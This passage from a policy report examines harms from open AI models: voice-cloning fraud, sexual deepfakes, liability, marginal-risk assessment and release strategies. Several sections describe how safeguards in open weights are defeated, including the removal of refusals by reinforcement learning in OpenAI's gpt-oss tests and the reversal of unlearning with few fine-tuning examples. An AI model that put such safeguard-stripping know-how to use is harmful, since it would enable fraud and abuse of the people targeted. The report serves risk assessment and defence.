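Economic theory predicts that banks will prevent more fraud if they have to pay for it. Frontier Economics tested this with data from 23 payment firms, along with surveys and interviews. After allowing for the time of year, it found that losses on transfers between British accounts were about 21 per cent lower after the rules took effect than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116, so a drop in payments does not explain the result.

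Much of the conflict with UK Finance's figures, which rose in 2025, arises because the two datasets date scams differently. Frontier Economics counted a scam when the victim made the payment rather than when the bank closed the claim. When it used the claim date and left out investment scams, the two datasets broadly agreed.

UK Finance (2026) replied that counting by payment date misses scams that victims take a long time to discover. This objection is fair because Frontier Economics used only scams that victims had reported within six months, to keep its comparison consistent. The 21 per cent fall it found is therefore weak evidence about investment fraud.

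The best evidence that the rules caused some of the fall comes from the banks that received stolen money. Before October 2024 these banks generally paid nothing, and afterwards they owed half of each refund. The five firms with the worst records cut the stolen money they received, relative to their payments, by 52 to 94 per cent. Among the five with the best records, the largest cut was 23 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain such large falls at all five of the worst firms, although firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next by chance.

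Interviews support the same explanation. One firm outside the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its defences. It added fraud-detection models and began holding risky payments for checks, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Other firms said they would have made many of the improvements anyway. Because the rules applied to every firm at once, Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms to compare and could not say how much of the fall the rules caused.

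Banks' total refunds did not rise, because lower fraud offset the higher refund rate, but they spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Criminals still usually keep the money when a victim is refunded. The banks that sent the payments recovered only 16 per cent of the value of qualifying claims.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the rules do not cover. Losses on personal payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Cryptocurrency fraud was already growing before the rules began, so the rules cannot explain all of that increase. Any fraud that did move is likely to cost individuals more, because victims have no right to a refund on these payments.

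Frontier Economics estimated that fraud fell by £91 million a year, after allowing for scams not yet reported. If the rules caused the whole £39 million rise in fraud abroad, subtracting that rise and the banks' extra costs leaves between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the net benefit is probably positive because fraud might have grown without the rules, partly through criminals' use of AI, but it could not measure that growth.

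Refunds do not seem to have made customers careless. Banks rejected only about 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution, and proven false claims made up 0.5 per cent by value. This is weak evidence, though, since most people did not know about the rules and so had no reason to change their behaviour.

### The platforms where scams begin

British banks object that they are the only businesses that have to refund victims, although most scams begin elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58 per cent of authorised fraud cases started on online platforms and 16 per cent through telecoms networks, according to Business Quarter. Each group of cases accounted for a third of the money lost. Banks returned £205.7 million to victims in those six months.

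Banks have an interest in making platforms share the cost of fraud, but platforms can prevent some of it. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one major platform, the platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts. Platforms may also earn money from the adverts they fail to stop. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had projected in internal documents that it would earn $16 billion, a tenth of its 2024 revenue, from adverts for scams and banned goods.

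The EU's new rules partly meet the banks' objection. A platform will have to compensate a bank that has refunded a customer if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The Commission is also using existing law, under which it accused Meta on 3 December 2026 of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts (PYMNTS, *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections*, 2026).

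Neither step would do much to help the woman who hears her grandson's voice on the telephone, because there was no advert for a platform to remove. The businesses best placed to help her are the telephone company that carried the call and the two banks. The person who published the voice model is further removed from the fraud than they are.

### Who the laws on sexual images bind

Since May 2025, the US Take It Down Act has made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. This includes AI-generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones, so an obvious fake may not be covered. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

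The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties. The Act does not make platforms publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they comply. It also gives victims no right to sue for damages, so although a picture may come down in two days, victims still have to cover any therapy, legal advice or lost earnings themselves.

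Medeiros and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the criminal ban deters people. They found that many members of the forums they studied knew about the regulations but were unconcerned. The forum posts date from June to November 2025, when the ban was in force but the removal duty was not. Members may have been unconcerned because they were anonymous and thought the police were unlikely to find them.

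British law applies at an earlier stage. An Act passed in 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if the image is never shared. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that their users will meet illegal content. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Ofcom has sent formal information notices to 4chan and to one of the other two sites they studied.

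| Party | US Take It Down Act | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of an image | If he publishes it or threatens to | For making, requesting or sharing it | For publishing it, under national laws due by June 2027 |
| Nudification service | Not for supplying the tool | Government announced a ban in December 2025 | Parliament and Council backed a ban in March 2026 |
| Social platform | Must remove images on request | Must assess and reduce risks | Must act on reports of illegal content |
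| Hosting platform | For images, not models | For illegal content; models less clear | For illegal content; models less clear |
| Model developer | No | If the tool is made for abuse | Depends on how the ban treats general models |

The proposed bans on nudification tools matter most for open models, because they apply to the people who supply the software. A ban could easily cover an app advertised for undressing women, but would be harder to apply to a general image model that can do the same thing after an hour of fine-tuning. The European Parliament's version exempted systems with effective safeguards, but it is unclear whether a safeguard that users can remove counts as effective.

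Lawmakers have been more willing to restrict tools for making sexual images of children. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" to create such images. Under this wording, someone who trains an adapter for this purpose could be guilty, but the developer of the underlying general model usually would not be. In June 2026 EU negotiators agreed on a directive that also creates new technological offences, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

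Medeiros and colleagues argue that laws still overlook the people who distribute models, write guides and teach newcomers. Even a law against making images does not deter someone who only supplies the adapter. Hosting platforms are the easiest of these suppliers to regulate, since they are known companies that control what appears on their sites. The researchers cite Civitai's ban on models of real people as evidence that a host can act effectively.

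### Whether a victim could sue the developer

A victim who wanted compensation from the developer of an open model would usually have to bring a civil claim. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, whether it took reasonable care, and whether any failure to do so caused the victim's loss.

Foreseeability is now the easiest of these to establish. In early 2022, a developer might have argued that it did not expect people to use an image generator for abuse. After several years of sexual deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, a company releasing an image or video model in 2026 could hardly make the same argument.

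The developer may also be the cheapest cost avoider for some kinds of misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that people use a new model to target 1,000 women, each of whom suffers harm worth £5,000. Filtering the training data would cost £200,000 and make the model useless to a tenth of the offenders. If those offenders gave up, 100 women would be spared harm worth £500,000 in total, and the filter would be worth its cost. But if the offenders switched to an older open model and still targeted 80 of those women, the benefit would fall to £100,000, half the cost of the filter. The developer would then no longer be a cheap avoider, although its model contributed to the harm.

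A victim who sues has to connect her injury to one developer's decision, but someone who modified the model, a hosting platform, an app maker and the offender may all have acted in between. Courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier liable for a crime that someone else deliberately committed. In voice-cloning fraud, the victim seldom knows which model produced the voice.

American courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to identify who caused an injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. This approach suits AI models poorly because models differ in their safeguards, whereas the pills were essentially identical. A careful developer with many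 users would have to pay for harm caused by less careful ones.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives victims another way to seek compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused her damage, but she does not need to prove carelessness. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a woman with depression caused by a deepfake might have a claim, but it does not cover purely financial loss, such as a stolen £10,000.

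Open-weight developers have further defences under the directive. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect most academics and hobbyists. Courts will have to decide whether this exclusion also protects a company that gives away a model to win customers for its paid services. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer, so a victim might have to pursue an anonymous fine-tuner. However, a developer whose product was defective cannot escape liability just because someone else's actions contributed to the damage.

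The main policy argument against developer liability is that it could discourage useful releases. A university group that publishes a speech model may earn nothing from it and be unable to insure against claims from strangers around the world. A large company could absorb the cost or keep its model closed. Strict liability might therefore leave open research, including research on detecting fakes, to the few organisations that can afford lawyers.

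A narrower rule would avoid some of that damage by making developers liable only if they skipped specified precautions, such as filtering sexual images from the training data. It would still not reach developers with no assets in the victim's country, or compensate people targeted with models already in circulation.

The case for making hosting platforms liable is stronger, at least for adapters that depict a particular person. A host can see the file, often with the target's name on it, and can easily remove it. At present, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from civil claims over what their users upload. Under EU law, hosts lose their protection if they learn of illegal content and fail to act, but an adapter may not be illegal in itself.

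Legislators could borrow the approach the EU has adopted for scam adverts. If a woman reported an adapter made to depict her and the host left it up, the host would be liable for harm from later downloads. She would not need to prove which company trained the base model, and a researcher who released a general model would not have to pay. Like other takedown rules, this one would not remove copies people had already saved or help women who didn't know about the adapter.

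## The marginal-risk framework and how it treats the distribution of harm

Rules on refunds and takedowns apply once people are misusing a model, but someone has to judge beforehand how much harm releasing it would add. Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for that judgement in February 2024, and later assessments have adopted its central idea of marginal risk.

### Six steps and two verdicts

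The method comes from computer security, where analysts describe a threat in detail before they decide what to do about it. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources;
2. describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models;
3. describe the existing defences, both technical and legal;
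4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences;
5. consider how easily defenders could respond to anything new, including by using open models themselves;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step needs a baseline to compare the open model against. The baseline can be older technology, such as web search, or a closed release of the same model. If the analyst uses the closed release, she needs to check whether its safeguards work.

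Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps and found that only one, on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, covered all six. A study of phishing, for example, did not examine whether machine-written emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases of their own.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people |
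|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Free tools already automated much of the search | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security; rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the tools are widespread |
| Added risk | No known malicious success with open models | Models fine-tuned to depict one person; documented victims |
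| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same tools and know their own systems | Models run on a phone or laptop; hosts can remove tailored ones |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep access to the best tools and use them | Misuse of models already released will continue |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

In a software test, the closed model ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both spotted a known flaw in the same piece of code. A hacker could therefore get this help from a closed service. The provider would find it hard to refuse such requests, because programmers check code for flaws all the time.

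### The two cases since 2024

The judgement that open models add little to the risk from software flaws is less secure now. Bengio and colleagues report that in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a break-in. The best open models were then less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so open models would probably gain similar abilities soon.

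Openness may also give attackers a greater advantage than it used to. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts a commercial AI service while it runs. The provider can disrupt this malware by suspending the attacker's account, but it could not do this if the attacker ran an open model on their own server.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do and fix them. However, Bengio and colleagues note that defenders in critical sectors such as energy hesitate to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality, while attackers can use whatever works. Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI had made cyber attacks more frequent or more severe overall. On this evidence, the marginal risk is uncertain and no longer clearly low.

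The verdict on sexual images has held up better, but the defence Kapoor and colleagues favoured has weakened. They thought it was too late to keep general image models out of circulation and recommended a crackdown on models tailored to make sexual images. Civitai's ban on models of real people showed that a host can do this, although many of the banned models resurfaced elsewhere. Newer general models such as Wan need only one photograph of a person, so an offender may not need a tailored model even if hosts delete every adapter of a real person's face.

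The baseline of closed models has changed too. In 2024 it was reasonable to assume that closed image generators would have working safeguards. An open generator adds a lot of risk compared with DALL-E 2, but much less compared with Grok in the two weeks after its photo-editing feature launched.

The verdict also applies to open models as a group. Stable Diffusion 1.x is already on many computers, so the marginal risk of releasing another open still-image generator today could be small even though the group's marginal risk is large. A model that made a previously difficult kind of abuse easy, such as creating realistic video from one photograph, would add more risk.

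### Applying the steps to cloned voices

For voice-cloning fraud, Kapoor and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone instead of making their own assessment. The paper fully covered the threat and the assumptions but only partly covered the other four steps. Researchers have since filled some of the gaps.

| Step | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Callers copy the voices of relatives, executives and officials | How often each happens |
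| Existing risk | British impersonation losses halved between 2021 and 2025 | A separate British count of fake relatives |
| Existing defences | Bank checks; refunds in some countries; ringing the person back | How often people ring back under pressure |
| Added risk | Closed services copy voices about as well as open models | Which tools criminals used |
| Ease of defence | Banks can delay payments; detectors catch many fakes | Detectors' accuracy on real scam calls |
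| Uncertainty | Many victims never learn that a voice was fake | How many cases this hides |

The most important missing figure is the share of frauds that criminals would have committed anyway. Suppose criminals use a new open voice model in 1,000 successful frauds that cost victims £2,000 each. If they would have committed 90 per cent of those frauds anyway, using a closed service or a human mimic, the release added 100 frauds and £200,000 of losses. If they would have committed only 30 per cent, it added 700 frauds and £1.4 million of losses.

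No police force or bank publishes that share. It is probably high at present, because several commercial services have asked users only to tick a box before cloning a voice. A model's marginal risk therefore depends partly on how closed services screen their customers. If every closed service began to check identities, more criminals would need an open model, and the marginal risk of a model already in circulation would rise.

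Bengio and colleagues describe the same shortage of data on fake content in general, where most evidence comes from databases of reported incidents.

### Ten banks or 5,000 households

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as additional risk to society, but a single figure for society may not show who bears the harm. Suppose two releases each add £10 million a year in fraud losses, making them equally harmful when measured by money lost. One costs ten banks £1 million each, and the other costs 5,000 households £2,000 each.

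A fuller count of harm would already distinguish frauds against 5,000 households from ten frauds against banks. The Home Office estimates that emotional harm, lost work and health care together cost £1,250 for an average fraud against an individual. Including these costs would add about £6 million for the households and very little for the banks.

The other difference is how much each loss matters to whoever bears it. Economists often assume that a pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common way to express this is to measure wealth on a logarithmic scale, so that losing half of one's savings counts the same whether they were £4,000 or £4 million. Suppose that each household has £4,000 in savings, and that the banks recover their £10 million by charging a million customers, who also have £4,000 each, an extra £10:

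Households: 5,000 × ln(4,000 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 3,466

Bank customers: 1,000,000 × ln(4,000 ÷ 3,990) ≈ 2,503

The release that hits households is about 1.4 times as bad. If the banks' losses fall instead on a million shareholders with £40,000 each, the second figure drops to about 250, and the release that hits households is nearly 14 times as bad. The result depends heavily on who bears the banks' losses, which no one can learn by testing the model.

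Defenders of the framework can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that Kapoor and colleagues never tell analysts to convert harm into money, and that their discussion of sexual images mentions emotional and psychological harm. An analyst could follow all six steps and report the added risk separately for each group of victims.

A developer might also object that it cannot know who will finally pay, because that depends on the law. British victims of authorised fraud recovered 61 per cent of their losses in 2025. At that rate the 5,000 households would bear £3.9 million of the £10 million, while American households might bear nearly all of it. Arguably, governments should also decide how much weight to give each group's losses.

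But an assessor doesn't have to choose any weights to report who would lose the money at first. If she publishes only a total, a government that cares who loses it can't find out from her report.

### Whose defences count

The third step can go wrong in a similar way if an analyst lists an institution's defences when the target is a person. Suppose criminals use cloned voices in 1,000 calls to companies and 1,000 calls to private people. Companies' rules about ringing back stop 98 per cent of their calls, and people's caution stops 80 per cent of theirs. The criminals succeed against 20 companies and 200 people. An analyst who assumed everyone was as well defended as the companies would expect 40 successes instead of 220.

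Kapoor and colleagues cite email filters as an existing defence that should work whether a person or a model wrote the message. This now looks optimistic, since the spam filter in the German university experiment let almost every email through. The university also had other protections that someone reading email at home would lack.

A bank's defences sometimes protect its customers. Delaying a payment, for example, gives a frightened customer time to ring her grandson. But software that verifies callers' voices doesn't protect her when she makes the payment herself.

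The framework allows for these differences, because Kapoor and colleagues say that the third step can cover the defences of particular organisations or countries. Their analysis of sexual images does this well. They consider what could help the person depicted, such as a non-profit that coordinates takedowns across platforms, and conclude that this help is inadequate. Analysts of fraud could do the same by naming the target in the first step and counting only the defences that protect that target.

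### A baseline that moves

Comparing a new model's risk with that of models already in circulation becomes a more lenient test with every release, because each new model joins the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and recommends that companies or regulators first set a limit on the total risk they will tolerate.

A fixed limit can also treat equally harmful models differently depending on when they are released. Suppose a government will tolerate £50 million a year of extra fraud from open models, and each release adds £9 million. The first five releases add £45 million, but a sixth would take the total to £54 million, so its developer would have to hold the model back even though it is no worse than the first five. Developers who expected this would have a reason to release early.

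Releases that come close together are even harder to judge. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully argue that criminals could have used the other's model instead. Both releases then have a marginal risk near zero, although criminals would have had neither model if both companies had withheld them.

Comparing a model with existing ones is still the right way to decide whether withholding it would prevent harm. If five similar models are available, withholding a sixth protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of it. But a government deciding how much to spend on defence, or whether to regulate all such releases, needs to know the total harm from all of them. An assessment could give both figures.

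The baseline can also improve. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not be enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the harm against the benefits of openness, or to count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. The framework also cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of, or make developers and platforms such as Civitai cooperate when it shows that they need to.

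Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify the model but not train one like it from scratch.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to remove the model's refusals. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

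The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. The hacking version did no better than o3 on any test. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker might manage that many while searching published code on his own computer, but would risk discovery on a live system.

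Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). They concluded that the release's marginal risk was small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. If anything, the comparison exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because they did not give the other models the same malicious training.

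METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2025). OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to catastrophic risks and to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the release was a good idea. OpenAI did not share the exact thresholds at which it would call a biological capability "High", so outsiders could not tell how close gpt-oss had come to them.

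Marginal risk is measured against a baseline that moves as new models are released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that other leading open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimated level of human experts. A release can therefore add almost nothing to a group of models that is already close to expert level. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

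The study covered biology and cybersecurity. Gpt-oss produces only text, so it cannot make sexual images or clone voices. It can write scam messages, but Wallace and colleagues mention phishing only as background.

A similar test of a voice or image model would cost far less, because it would imitate an attacker with only a home computer and a few hours to spend. The developer could use the new model to copy the voices of consenting volunteers, record how much audio and skill this took, and then repeat the test with models already in circulation. This would show what the new model made easier, but not how many criminals would use it.

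### Thresholds for frontier models

Tse and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI. They ask developers to consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how much harm society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The framework gives no formula for this, so the developer has to make an overall judgement.

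The framework's unacceptable outcomes include cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Under the framework, developers should suspend a release that crosses one of these red lines, while lesser risks may call for a restricted or staged release. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to periodically review whether the combined trend in capabilities should change the threshold. This partly answers the moving-baseline criticism, although they set no limit on the total.

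The marginal-risk framework covers the distribution of harm less fully. It treats society's ability to absorb harm as a property of the whole society, with examples such as digital literacy, computer security and screening of DNA orders, so a country with strong banks and poorly protected pensioners could seem resilient on average. The same model files are also available in every country, whatever its defences.

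Deepfakes and phishing appear in the framework only in a passage about missing labels on AI-generated content. An automated scam that reached millions of people might count as large-scale manipulation, but a fake nude shared within one school would not. It is unclear whether 10,000 separate cases like that would count.

The framework probably excludes most image and voice generators, because it covers general-purpose models close to the frontier. It also recommends only light measures for open models well behind the best closed ones. That makes sense for biological weapons, where a weaker model should give less help. It works badly for sexual images, since SDXL, released in 2023, was still one of the most common starting points for the sexual models that 4chan users shared in 2026.

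Bengio and colleagues give individual victims more attention. Their chapter on risks opens with fraud and sexual imagery, and they suggest defences such as public education and legal liability for people who make or spread undisclosed fakes. They admit there is little evidence on whether such measures work against AI. For open models, however, they recommend testing before release to avoid catastrophic harm, and they discuss marginal risk for society as a whole.

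### The case for putting catastrophes first

There are good reasons for this emphasis. If publishing a model carried a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths from a single decision. Societies also may not get a chance to learn from a first catastrophe, whereas they can learn from fraud, as Britain did when it changed its refund rules after years of recorded losses.

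A method that looks for evidence of added harm can miss dangers of this kind. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that open models are safe. Fraud and sexual deepfakes already have victims whom researchers can count, so assessing those harms depends less on imagining the worst case.

Because specialists' time is limited, a developer that had to test for every possible harm might test badly for the worst ones. Small developers would struggle most with a long list of tests. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to frontier models partly to avoid burdening others who publish open models.

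These are strong arguments about what the developer of a frontier language model should test first. They are much weaker for a company that makes only image or voice generators, because it has no biological tests for other testing to displace. The people most likely to be harmed by misuse of its model are individuals, and a test with a few volunteers would cost it little. Under thresholds that cover only catastrophes, such a company could publish a voice cloner without checking whether it made fraud easier.

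## Release decisions, safeguards and staged access

After estimating how much risk a model would add, a developer has to decide how to release it, and publishing the weights is one option. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of access. The last column of the table shows roughly how much control the developer keeps at each level.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
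|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Its own staff | Anything |
| Gradual or staged | A group that grows step by step | Stop before the next step |
| Hosted | The public, through a website or app | Refuse requests, suspend users, withdraw the model |
| Cloud or programming interface | Programmers who build it into their own products | The same, with a poorer view of the final users |
| Downloadable | Anyone with suitable hardware | Publish a better version and hope people switch |
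| Fully open | The same people, who also get the training data and code | The same |

Developers lose the most control between the fourth level and the fifth. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. A developer unsure about misuse therefore keeps more options by starting near the top of the table, although everyone who would make good use of the weights has to wait.

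### GPT-2 and Voice Engine

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a model that continues a passage of text. In February 2019 it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had trained and published their own model of similar size.

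That outcome may have occurred because the stages gave people time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage. Each stage was irreversible because OpenAI published the weights, so it could have cancelled the next size but could not have recalled any model it had already released.

OpenAI was more cautious with Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explains that the company developed the model in late 2022, began private tests with a few partners a year later, and would not release it widely for the time being. The partners had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

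OpenAI still restricts voice cloning. Any customer can now create an invented voice by describing it in words, but only approved customers can copy a real one. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the speaker must read out a set sentence giving consent, and the voice in that recording must match the sample. A fraudster who has found a clip of somebody's grandson online does not have that recording. He might fake one with another cloning tool, but he could then use that tool for the fraud itself.

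The magician who copied President Biden's voice did so with ElevenLabs two months before OpenAI announced its decision, so closed competitors had already made OpenAI's restraint largely ineffective against fraud. Open models later let people clone voices without an account. In January 2026 the Qwen Team released one that needs only three seconds of audio, under a licence that allows almost any use. In the team's own tests, the model's clones resembled the original speakers more closely than those of ElevenLabs in all ten languages.

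OpenAI's caution may still have helped in other ways. The company publicly warned banks to stop identifying customers by voice, although UK Finance was still describing voice-recognition software as effective two years later. OpenAI also showed that a company can sell synthetic speech without letting every customer copy a stranger's voice.

### Publishing a model without its cloning component

Some speech developers publish most of a model but withhold the part that copies voices, an approach the six levels do not quite capture.

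The speaker encoder is the part of a voice-cloning model that processes the recording to be copied. Without it, the model can speak only in voices that the developer has supplied. In July 2025 the French laboratory Kyutai released a speech model with hundreds of ready-made voices but no encoder, which it said it withheld to prevent abuse (Kyutai, 2025). On Kyutai's own measure of how closely a clone resembles its source, the complete model scored 77 in English, against 57 for the better of two ElevenLabs systems. Criminals still had alternatives, since Kyutai also listed a score of 82.5 for CSM, an open-weight competitor.

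Mistral AI has similarly withheld voice copying from a public release, whatever its motive. Its *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* offers 20 preset voices with the weights and directs people who want others to the company's own platform. The downloaded model returns an error message when given a recording to copy, because the public files lack the encoder, according to vLLM's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*.

Leaving out a component is harder to bypass than a filter, because users can't turn on something they never received. A skilled person might train a replacement encoder or fine-tune the model on a new voice, but that takes much more work than uploading a clip. Most honest users lose little. For example, a programmer who wants a voice assistant that runs privately on her own computer can use a preset voice.

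Kyutai's restraint ended in January 2026, when it released a much smaller model that runs on an ordinary processor. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, the model can clone a voice from any recording when people run it on their own machines. Kyutai's terms forbid cloning without consent, and users had to go through an access step to download the cloning files. OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* then offered the files without that step, which the licence permitted.

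### Microsoft's attempt to withdraw VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code after discovering that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Its first announcement had gone further, saying that Microsoft had disabled the project until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible" (Microsoft, 2025).

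Microsoft could not meet that standard, because anyone who had downloaded the model could keep using and sharing it. The company disabled its own download of the larger version, but its documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, still links to the weights of the smaller one. Someone else's converted copy of the larger version, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, remained on Hugging Face.

The withdrawal may have put off a few newcomers, who had to find a copy and trust whoever had posted it. By contrast, when OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update, every user lost access to it. Microsoft did not describe the misuse or say how common it was, so outsiders cannot judge whether misuse fell afterwards. Microsoft published another, smaller speech model that December.

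### Safeguards that last after publication

Once people can edit a model's weights, an effective safeguard has to be part of the weights, because users can delete a separate filter and ignore a licence. Tse and colleagues still see some value in filters, which prevent accidental misuse, deter the least skilled offenders and give honest app makers a base to build on.

Filtering the training data is the best-supported method. A model trained without sexual images must be taught to make them before anyone can misuse it that way, which takes examples, time and some skill. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which language models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had tried to correct them after training. But a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping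 to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Making nude pictures is probably one of the simpler abilities, since hobbyists routinely teach image models new subjects with small sets of pictures.

Filtering also does nothing about material the user supplies. Tse and colleagues describe this problem for language models, which can use dangerous information somebody gives them even if they never learned it. An offender might similarly make a fake nude with an older image model and ask a filtered video model to animate it.

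A second method, unlearning, alters a finished model so that it performs badly at one thing. It is cheaper than retraining on cleaner data, but most versions are fragile. Researchers have reversed unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report* update. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough.

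Some newer methods are designed to make models resist fine-tuning itself. Kamachee and colleagues describe one by Abdalla and others that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, while the model could still learn harmless subjects. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a few examples. If a home computer ran one step a second, it would complete 2,500 steps in about 42 minutes and 28,800 in eight hours. The result is therefore little evidence that the method would stop someone who left the computer running overnight. Tse and colleagues add that the tests researchers use can make such defences look more durable than they are.

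A larger difficulty is that only one person has to defeat a safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing it takes £2,000 of skilled work. Very few offenders would pay that. But if one enthusiast does the work and 10,000 people download the result, the cost averages 20p each. Hosting platforms can restore some of the original barrier by deleting the altered model, so a safeguard built into the weights is worth more when hosts enforce their rules.

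Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning shows a developer how well its safeguards withstand tampering, though it does not prevent misuse. Sending harmful requests to a model shows only how it behaves before anyone has tampered with it. OpenAI ran the harder test, with fine-tuning, on gpt-oss, but developers of image and video models seem not to have done the same.

### What ten video developers reported

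Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open video models and wrote to all the developers. They found no reported use of unlearning, protection against tampering, tests after hostile fine-tuning or staged deployment for any of the ten models.

Only Alibaba, in its single sentence about Wan, and the developers of CogVideoX, in an e-mail, said they had filtered sexual material from their training data. Two developers had tested whether their models could make sexual content. The most common measure, taken by five developers, was a licence term prohibiting non-consensual sexual images, which nobody can enforce.

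Some developers may have done more than they disclosed. Kamachee and colleagues looked only for reports in English, although several of the developers are Chinese, and only the CogVideoX team replied. The researchers also observe that a company that describes its safeguards invites criticism of them, so saying nothing can be easier.

The developer of a video model could first offer it through its own website, then let customers fine-tune it on the company's computers, and publish the weights last. During the first two stages, the developer would see what people asked for and what they tried to teach the model. If many users uploaded photographs of women and asked for sexual videos, the developer could retrain the model before losing control of it.

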